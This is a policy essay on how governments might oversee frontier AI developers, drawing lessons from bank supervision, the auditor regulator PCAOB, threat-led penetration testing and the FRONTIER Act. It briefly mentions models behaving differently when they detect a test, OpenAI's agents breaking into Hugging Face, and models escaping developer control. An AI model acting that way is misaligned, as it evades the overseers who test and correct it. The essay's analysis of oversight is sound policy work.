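Another reason was how much proof examiners thought they needed. Staff told the reviewers about pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they had told the parent company to expect an agreement on its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. No written policy required any of this, and the reviewers concede that its effect on the bank is hard to judge. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calls the conclusions about supervisory culture the most interesting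 in the review and also the most nebulous. The account is still plausible because it fits the autumn 2021 decision, when examiners suspected bad governance but waited for a further examination to prove it.

The Federal Reserve Board, which grades each Reserve Bank's supervision every year, also missed the problem. In 2022 it gave the San Francisco team responsible for large banks its top grade, "strong". Some of the officials doing the grading had also taken part in the supervisory decisions. For AI, this is a reason to have someone outside the supervisor check its work.

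In *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve's inspector general recommended guidance that would make examiners of large banks assess "forward-looking risks" alongside financial indicators. An AI examiner would have to assess such risks constantly.

### American changes since 2025

American agencies have since moved towards less intrusive supervision. In October 2025 the two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule that would largely limit formal findings to breaches of the law and practices likely to cause material financial harm. That autumn, senior supervisors at the Federal Reserve told examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and documents. The Federal Reserve was also planning the staff cuts that Tarullo criticises.

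In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also changed how it rates large bank holding companies. A company rated "deficient" in one of the three areas can now still count as "well managed", and a deficient rating no longer creates a presumption of enforcement. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had exactly one deficient rating in August 2022, seven months before it failed, so it would have counted as well managed under the new rule.

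Supporters of the changes can point out that examiners made many findings about the bank's computer systems but only one about its interest-rate risk. Opponents can reply that examiners had found the bank's weak governance but lost time proving that it mattered.

The opponents have the better argument when it comes to AI. A bank examiner who ignores paperwork can still look at the losses on a bank's bonds. There is no agreed measure of an AI model's risk, so an examiner has to rely much more on how carefully the company tests, monitors and keeps records. If she could act only on proven material harm, she might have to wait until a model had already caused it.

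### The government institutes that test AI

CAISI and UK AISI are the closest thing AI has to government examiners, but they work under voluntary agreements with developers and lack an examiner's general power to demand a company's records, rate it or order it to repair a safeguard. Their advantage is access to government secrets. A government can tell its own testers how a hostile state breaks into power stations, for example, and they can build a test around those methods without revealing them to a private company. The classified cyber benchmark under Trump's June 2026 order depends on this access.

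In March 2026 Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and the British government's AI "champion" for financial services, proposed that the government test the general-purpose models that British banks use, most of which come from American companies. According to *Retail Banker International*, summarising a report in the *Financial Times*, she argued that banks assume the developers have done the necessary checks, but nobody has assessed the models independently. A common test would save each bank from repeating the same work, and she saw it as a "fail-safe" on top of the banks' own checks. Rees thought UK AISI was the obvious body to run it, because companies far beyond finance use the same models.

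She said that Ollie Ilott, the official who founded the institute, had received the idea well. A government spokesperson then told the newspaper that the institute focused on frontier AI security research and that the government was "not exploring expanding its remit into assurance".

The refusal is defensible because UK AISI looks for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, while a bank also needs to know whether a model protects customers' data and gives reliable answers about a mortgage. A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other. To do both kinds of testing, the institute would have to give its specialists a second job or hire many more people.

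In July, Rees and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group published a broader plan that moved the job to industry. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) recommends a voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would check AI providers against agreed standards. Regulators might eventually accept its certificates as evidence of basic checks, though each bank would remain responsible for how it used the model. The plan gives the scheme only medium priority. Nobody is bound to carry out the plan, because it is an independent report and the UK government that published it has since left office.

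### Experts who report to the regulator

A regulator can also use private experts when it needs them. Section 166 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", often an accountancy or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It can approve an expert whom the firm proposes and pays, or appoint the expert itself and recover the cost from the firm. In both cases the firm must help the expert and allow the expert to speak to the regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority keeps a panel of expert firms it has already vetted for different subjects.

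The expert delivers the report to the regulator, which normally keeps it confidential. In February 2018, however, a parliamentary committee published a full report that the Financial Conduct Authority had commissioned but declined to release. The report examined how a unit of the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses.

A similar power would be useful after an AI accident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate. They initially had two days on site and returned twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.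 Under a rule like section 166, a regulator could have appointed the same three people and kept them on site until they had finished.

British regulators may be able to do something like this to AI developers without a new law. The Treasury can already designate suppliers on which the financial system depends as "critical third parties", and the regulators can then require skilled-person reports on them. Rees and Dhawan recommend assessing the main AI and cloud providers for designation. Designation would cover only the services that matter to finance, so the regulators would have reason to ask whether a model was likely to fail at a bank, but probably not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

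The arrangement's weakness is that the regulator has to know what to ask. An official who had never heard of models behaving differently when they detect a test would probably not commission an expert to look for this behavior.

### Licensed attacks on live systems

Regulators also use private experts to test banks' cyber defences. In threat-led penetration testing, skilled hackers attack a bank's live systems using the methods of real criminals or hostile states. The Bank of England launched its scheme for these tests, CBEST, in 2014.

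In a CBEST test, a threat intelligence company first works out who might attack the bank and how. Penetration testers then try those attacks. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about this, so the test also shows whether the security staff notice the intruders and respond properly. Afterwards the bank agrees a repair plan with its supervisor. The bank chooses and pays the testers, but they must hold accreditation from CREST, a non-profit industry body. The regulators see the results and publish only the weaknesses that many firms share, without naming the firms.

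In the European Union, the European Central Bank and national central banks published a common method, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and countries could choose whether to adopt it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for the financial firms that the authorities select, normally at least once every three years. The act doesn't create a licence for testers. It sets conditions that a firm must check before it hires them:

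- a good reputation, and proven expertise in threat intelligence and penetration testing;
- certification by an accreditation body, or adherence to a formal code of conduct;
- an independent report on how they manage the risks of the test, including the protection of confidential information;
- insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

More detailed rules from 2025 require an outside team to have a leader with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The authority approves the systems to be tested, receives a summary of the findings and the repair plan, and issues an attestation so that regulators in other countries need not repeat the test. The largest banks must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must hire outsiders for every third test.

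AI developers could copy the secrecy of these tests. A tester might open ordinary customer accounts and spend twelve weeks trying to get a model's help with an attack on a dummy company, with only a few of the developer's managers aware of the test. The test would show whether the filters blocked the requests and whether the staff who look for misuse noticed the accounts. If those staff knew the dates and account names in advance, the test would not show whether they could detect misuse without warning.

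The experience requirements would be harder to copy. Few people have spent five years testing AI agents that can attack a network on their own, because capable agents of this kind are new. A regulator could count experience in ordinary hacking and require someone on the team to have recent experience with AI models.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices and give them the kind of access employees have. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" resemble resident bank examiners, but they have been working without a regulator's backing. Each company chooses its evaluators and negotiates their terms.

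#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. It first chose Accenture, a consulting company that was already its business partner, but on 15 October it announced that a team from METR had also started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

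The team cannot see customers' data or Anthropic's exchanges with its lawyers. Anthropic also withholds the architecture of its models, because the evaluators may work for its rivals too. It says it will generally try to share this information when the matter is important enough. METR can publish its conclusions without approval. Anthropic may redact passages only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can complain publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

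These terms seem to have taken some negotiation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who say that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, but it still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

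Six people is also a small team for the job. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) that the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Silicon Valley Bank was much simpler to understand than Anthropic, yet the 15 people the Federal Reserve had assigned to it at the end of 2022 did not prevent its failure.

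#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give its four assessors less freedom. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, and Transluce has a six-week pilot. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

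Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. He points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Under a rule he quotes from Apollo's agreement, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would seem odd to a bank examiner. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe such limits as essential to the agreement.

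Shortly before OpenAI announced the agreements, it dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, remaining employees could reasonably hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem. American law forbids banks to dismiss employees for reporting possible violations to a banking regulator, and an AI law could give the same protection to people who speak to a licensed tester.

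#### What deep access has found so far

The most informative result of deep access comes from a separate project that METR began at Anthropic before the embedded programme. Over about eleven weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, 2026). METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

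METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's access to more than the public report was worthwhile, because an outsider without it could hardly have reached that second conclusion.

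Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would have given other companies "a roadmap" for going faster and so increased the risk.

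McCandlish may be right, and bank examiners also keep their evidence secret, but they give all of it to a supervisor that can order the bank to change. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows METR to warn the public without showing the evidence, but no supervisor is in place to read the full version and act on it. A law could fill this gap by requiring evaluators to send their unredacted reports to a government agency, while still letting the developer remove secrets from the published versions.

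### The case for and against public testers

A publicly paid tester doesn't depend on a developer for fees or future contracts. It can use classified information, and a statute can give it access that the company would otherwise refuse. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes private evaluators as having much less power than the companies they assess, and possibly conflicts of interest. Public employment would remove much of that problem. It would do less about the other limitation NPR's interviewees describe, that tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in the real world.

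Pay is the most immediate difficulty. In 2025 UK AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is generous for the British civil service but far below what leading developers pay their best researchers. Some people will accept less money for interesting work in the public interest, but a government that depends on them will still lose staff to the companies they test. An examiner who hopes to join a developer soon also has a motive to treat it leniently.

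Staffing can also fall behind the workload. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. AI is growing quickly, so its supervisor would need a budget that grows with the industry, perhaps funded by a levy on all large developers. If the levy were set by law, no single developer could use it to reward or punish its tester.

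Political control is harder to deal with. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank became more hesitant after their superiors' priorities changed, although the law had not. AI testers could be more exposed, because governments want their own countries' developers to succeed and often buy from them. When the US Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it also told the centre to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American technology companies. That task makes it awkward for an institute to report that an American model is dangerous. A fixed term for the institute's director and a duty to publish at least its main conclusions would make quiet interference harder, but neither would stop a determined government from cutting the institute's budget.

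These problems are reasons not to rely on public testers for everything, but a government needs some public testers even if private firms do most of the testing. The skilled-person system is one model for dividing the work. A few dozen well-paid officials could decide what to investigate, appoint private specialists at the developer's expense and read the full reports. They could also notice when a private tester had been too lenient with a developer, if they kept enough technical skill to repeat some of the tests themselves.

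## Private testers licensed by a government agency

A government can also license private organisations to do the testing. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment, has developed this idea under the name "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcome it wants, for example that no model on sale gives real help with a biological weapon. It licenses several private regulators, each with its own tests and rules for reaching that outcome. Every developer must pay a licensed regulator of its choice for oversight. Officials supervise the private regulators and can withdraw a licence if a regulator's clients turn out to be dangerous. Hadfield set out the idea for AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

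AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises such schemes but summarises the case for them fairly. The case is based on competition as well as the familiar problems of hidden risks and outdated rules. Private regulators are closer to the technology than officials are, and fear of losing clients to rivals should make them keep their methods up to date.

Dean Ball, who proposed with Ramakrishnan that governments regulate AI firms rather than models, calls his own version "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropists, turned Ball's version into model legislation. Fathom calls the private testers independent verification organisations (IVOs), the name that American bills now use. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary scheme in which developers that take part get a certificate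 that others can trust and more certainty about their legal position.

A careless developer can look for a lenient tester under Hadfield's compulsory scheme but can't avoid testing altogether, whereas it can simply stay out of Fathom's voluntary one. The government can attract more developers to the voluntary scheme by offering them more protection from lawsuits, but that protection also gives them less reason to be careful. Whether the trade makes developers more careful overall depends largely on how hard the certificate is to get.

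### The regulator of company auditors

The nearest financial precedent is the regulation of company auditors. Until 2002 the American accounting profession largely policed itself. Then the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed within months of each other. Both had published false accounts that the same firm, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American securities markets. The SEC appoints the Board's members and approves its rules and budget. Most of the Board's money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies.

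Besides registering audit firms, the Board writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes them for breaking the rules. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. The inspectors pick some of the firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and read the auditors' working papers. Suppose a retailer claimed to have $40 million of goods in its warehouses and the auditor accepted the figure without checking any of them. The inspectors would record a deficiency even if the goods were all there, because the auditor had signed its opinion without enough evidence.

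Inspectors found deficiencies of this kind in 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. These rates overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors pick audits that are more likely to have deficiencies. They are still high for a profession that has had a licensing regulator for more than twenty years.

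Inspection seems to make auditors more careful. For years, some countries refused to let the Board's inspectors in, so only some foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States could expect a visit. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, compared the two groups in 2016. Auditors who were open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, though other differences between the countries may explain part of this.

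Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspectors. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, partly because some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect and then revised the paperwork. A regulator of AI testers would have to keep secret which cases it plans to inspect.

The Board has become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill, so the Board survived. The SEC's new chairman then asked the Board's head to resign, and she did so that July. By early 2026 the Board had a new head and an SEC-approved budget of $362 million, down from $400 million the year before. A regulator of AI testers could likewise be abolished or greatly weakened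 after an election.

### The FRONTIER Act and its two outside reviewers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American plan for licensing AI testers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party. They had published a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats, says he backed that draft so that they could develop a better bill from it, and he credits researchers, experts and civil society groups with helping (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

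The bill, H.R. 9925, has made little progress. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by 9 September. In late November, Tam still counted bipartisan bills of this kind as pending. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

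The bill applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in California's failed SB 1047. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The companies' duties depend on their size over the previous 36 months. For each size below, a company must reach both the revenue and spending figures.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
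|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside reviewer | Auditor, who needs no licence | The same auditor, plus a licensed IVO |
| What the reviewer has to establish | Whether the company followed its own published safety framework | For the IVO, whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough |
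| Frequency | Every year | For the IVO, continuous work with a report at least every six months |

The unlicensed auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or hired people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But no official checks this before the audit starts. The developer decides whether the auditor qualifies, and a firm with one suitable consultant could plausibly claim that it does.

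The revenue test leaves a gap for developers that spend heavily but earn little. A company that spent $12 billion on a frontier model and earned $40 million in three years would not count as large, so it would need neither an auditor nor an IVO. If it earned $400 million, it would need only an auditor. Having few customers does not make a developer's model safer, and several AI companies have raised billions before selling much.

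The official in charge may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if ordinary companies begin to train models of that size without creating much danger. But if developers learn to build dangerous models more cheaply, Congress would have to change the law to lower the thresholds.

### Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO must assess the developer's safeguards and management. It will need model tests to do this, since it can't tell whether a filter is adequate without knowing what the model could do if the filter failed. The bill leaves the choice of tests to the IVO's plan and to later regulations. The bill also covers the developer's internal use of its models, so the IVO has to look at risks that arise before any customer gets access.

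The safeguards must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, they do so if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

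On the simplest reading, the IVO would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose it expects a model to bring $20 billion of benefits and thinks the worst accident would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. Two competent testers could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened.

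The IVO also has to estimate the model's benefits, a task outside the expertise of people who specialise in hacking or biology. The developer will have sales forecasts, but it has a strong interest in high ones. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw might still have to call the safeguards acceptable because the model is expected to be so useful. A bank examiner, by contrast, may fault a bank for holding too little cash without first estimating the benefits of its loans.

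### How a tester would get a licence

The bill gives the licensing power to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. An organisation that wants a licence has to submit a plan with:

- the benchmarks, technology, measures and methods it would use to assess developers;
- its procedure for recommending repairs and checking that the developer has made them;
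- its method for keeping up with changes in the technology and in the companies;
- the subcontractors it wants to use;
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and of the subcontractors.

The plan shows Hadfield's influence, because testers propose their methods and officials judge whether they are good enough. It fits less well with Fathom's principle that the developer, the tester and the standard-setter should be separate. An agency without its own benchmark for biological weapons will probably judge the first applicant's benchmark by the applicant's arguments for it. To do better, the agency would need its own scientists or help from CAISI, which is in the same department.

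The Under Secretary must then make at least two findings. The first is that the applicant has shown it is independent of the AI industry, under conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary would write. The second is that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach the acceptable level of risk.

Nobody could meet the second condition if it were taken literally, because a tester can't ensure that a developer will follow its advice. An Under Secretary who wanted the scheme to work would read it more loosely, as requiring a sound plan, but one who disliked the scheme could use the wording to turn applicants away. A very large developer doesn't have to hire an IVO until the Under Secretary has licensed one with the capacity to take on the work, and then has up to a year to do so. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone,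 the duty would never begin.

Expert panels could help with technical questions. The bill requires procedures for setting up panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. A panel of virologists might notice that an applicant's biology benchmark tested textbook knowledge rather than the practical steps at which most amateurs fail. The Under Secretary could ignore a panel's advice, but would find that awkward to explain if something later went wrong.

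Subcontracting helps with the problem Desai described, that people who can attack a model and people who can audit a company usually work in different places. An accounting firm might hold the licence, examine the developer's records itself and hire a small non-profit to attack the filters. The firm would remain responsible for the whole assessment and sign the report. The non-profit would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality for its share of the work. The arrangement would let small specialist groups take part without building a large compliance department. But it could also turn the licence holders into general contractors who know little about AI, so the Under Secretary would need to check carefully who would do the tests.

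### How a tester could lose it

The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence for findings that include a misleading plan, a serious departure from that plan, a loss of independence, methods that new technology has made obsolete, and a failure to meet the IVO's other duties. Most unusually, an IVO also loses its licence if the models it has verified fail to reach the acceptable level of risk, unless it found the problem, recommended an adequate fix and can show that the developer's failure to make the fix was the cause.

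Suppose an IVO reports in March that a developer's filter misses requests in Finnish for help with nerve agents, and recommends a fix. The developer does nothing, and by June the gap has made the model's risks greater than its benefits. The IVO keeps its licence, which it would have lost if it had missed the gap in March.

This gives a tester a strong reason to look hard for problems and put them in writing. It may also encourage testers to write down everything. A long list of minor recommendations takes little effort and helps protect the IVO from blame, but the developer's engineers then have to work out which ones matter. At Silicon Valley Bank, a long list of findings likewise did little to draw attention to interest-rate risk.

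Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence when there are few testers to choose from. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms. In 2005, federal prosecutors let KPMG settle a case over illegal tax shelters instead of bringing charges that might have destroyed it, and many observers thought they did so partly because they feared being left with three firms. If only two IVOs were licensed to assess the largest AI developers, revoking one licence would leave the other IVO without a competitor. The Under Secretary's regulations could include milder steps, since the bill calls for rules on when an IVO must take corrective action as well as when it must lose its licence.

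Congress seems to have expected a shortage of testers. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs. The report would cover how many testers have licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out, and how independent they are of the AI industry. Congress would get a view of the market from outside the agency that grants the licences, but it could not use the report to judge the quality of the assessments, since the Office would not have to repeat any of them.

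### No test to pass before release

The FRONTIER Act does not require a model to pass a test before its developer releases it. A few provisions come close, and someone who read only a summary could think it does.

The bill requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how the developer sets its own risk thresholds, how it uses a third party to assess them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The bill doesn't specify how long before release the third party has to do its work, or what result would be good enough.

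Every frontier developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new model, including the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. A developer could publish a report that no outsider had contributed to and release the model the same day. A large developer must register with the Commerce Department before it develops or operates a frontier model, but it only has to provide names, addresses and owners and pay a fee, without any testing.

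The IVO reports on its own timetable rather than whenever a model is released. It might report in April and next in October, and the developer could release two new models in between. The IVO must send an extra report if it learns that its earlier conclusions no longer hold, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a major change to a model, but neither stops the release. The Secretary of Commerce could stop it with an emergency order, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

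The bill therefore provides for something closer to bank supervision than to drug approval. Amodei's plan for blocking releases would need a further law.

### What the states have done

American states have acted sooner than Congress, but none of Connecticut, Illinois and California both licenses testers and requires developers to hire them. In the spring of 2026, Connecticut passed a broad AI law creating a multi-year pilot. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and a certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it, according to AI Frontiers. This is close to Fathom's model. A limit of five keeps the department's work manageable while still giving developers a choice.

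Illinois has created demand for auditors with SB 315, its law on yearly compliance audits.

#### How SB 813 became law

California passed two laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of them, SB 813, which Fathom supported, on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued nine days later, confirms this, referring to legislation he had signed that month to certify IVOs and regulate AI auditors. AI Frontiers incorrectly reported that SB 813 had failed in the 2026 session.

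The legislature removed most of what had made SB 813 controversial. An early version let the attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. By January 2026, a new state commission had replaced the attorney general in the bill. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of that version. Later amendments replaced the commission with the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

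#### What SB 813 does

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how AI auditors can apply for designation as an IVO, what they must show and how they can lose the designation. Applicants must describe their qualifications and methods. The agency must consider their expertise and independence, and whether they can assess a model's risks and choose suitable measures. It can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

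The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO. It replaces the old presumption of reasonable care with a much weaker rule, under which an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An organisation can assess AI risks without being designated an IVO, so the designation is an accreditation rather than a licence.

The agency must also set up working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help it identify standards and write the criteria. The engineers know things about the models that state officials don't. But they would also help decide who may test their employers' models, and might prefer criteria that their usual testers already meet. Including engineers from competing companies gives some protection against one company writing the rules for itself, but not against all of them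 preferring easy rules.

#### The register of auditors

AB 1405 is closer to a licensing system. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California unless they are on a state register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

Getting on the register looks much easier than getting an IVO licence under the federal bill. An auditor provides its contact details, the laws it audits under, its certifications, a description of its services and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The auditor must then follow rules of conduct, such as a ban on evaluating its own earlier work. Accounting firms in good standing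 with the state's Board of Accountancy can meet some of the requirements through the rules they already follow.

An audit is covered if it checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes an audit of whether a developer followed the safety framework California requires it to publish, but not a test of whether a new model could break into an office network, unless some law required that test. People who check the paperwork around dangerous-capability tests would therefore have to register, but the people who run the tests might not.

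The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the state agency estimated an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. This might pay for a register and some investigations. The PCAOB spends at least about 40 times as much, though it inspects the auditors of thousands of companies.

Newsom's order of 18 September brought some of the work forward. It requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and complete important work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. It also calls for advice by 16 November 2026 on whether to go further, for example by placing an IVO inside every frontier developer or having IVOs verify the safety reports that developers already file. Hadfield is one of the four advisers, according to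 *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

#### If Congress passed the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk auditing and verification. Illinois's compulsory audits would be at risk, though lawyers could dispute whether "new" covers laws already passed. California's two laws and Connecticut's pilot would be more likely to survive, because they regulate testers and don't require developers to hire one. But California probably could not go further and require an IVO inside every laboratory.

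The sponsors want one national standard instead of fifty state ones. But the states could then do little to replace the federal scheme if it turned out to be weak or if the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO.

### Whether competition would raise standards

Defenders of private testers expect competition to improve testing. A tester that found a faster way to measure a model's hacking skill could charge less or deliver its report sooner, and rivals would have to catch up. Private testers could also pay engineers more than a government can, and UK AISI's salaries show how useful that would be.

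These are good reasons to expect cheaper and quicker tests, but not strict ones, because the developer chooses and pays the tester in all of these schemes. A developer that expects to release a model in May does not want to hear that it needs three more months of work, so it has a reason to choose a tester that is less likely to say so. This is AI Frontiers' main objection.

Evidence from finance gives the objection a good deal of support. For many years, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the market for rating companies' debts, and the companies that wanted the ratings paid for them. Then a third agency, Fitch, began to take a larger share. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, two finance professors, found in 2011 that as Fitch grew, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would fail to pay.

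Registration does not prevent this either. BF Borgers, a small audit firm in Colorado, was registered with the PCAOB and had hundreds of listed clients. In May 2024 the SEC barred it permanently after finding that its work on more than 1,500 company filings had not followed auditing standards. Some clients may not have known how bad the audits were, but poor work had evidently not driven clients away, since the firm had become one of the busiest auditors of American listed companies.

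Hadfield proposes that the government judge private regulators by their results. A tester that won clients by being lenient would lose its licence when those clients' models caused harm. This could work well for common harms. If one tester's clients failed to block fraud that took money from a thousand customers a year, and the figure for another tester's clients was a hundred, officials could see which tester was better.

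Catastrophes are too rare for the agency to judge testers by how many occur. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year under a lenient tester and 1% under a strict one, the lenient tester would have about a 90% chance of a clean record after five years, and the strict one about a 95% chance. The agency would most likely see no catastrophes under either tester, and the lenient one might well have more clients.

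The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this, because an IVO can lose its licence for verifying a model with inadequate safeguards even if nothing has gone wrong yet. But someone has to discover that the safeguards were inadequate. Another tester might do so after the developer changes firms, or a customer might happen to find a way around the filter. Otherwise, officials have to look for the problem themselves.

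Many testers would have to compete before a developer could compare their methods and choose the best. With a few very large developers as customers, the market may well have too few testers for that, yet enough for a developer to get an easy report, which takes only one tester willing to write it.

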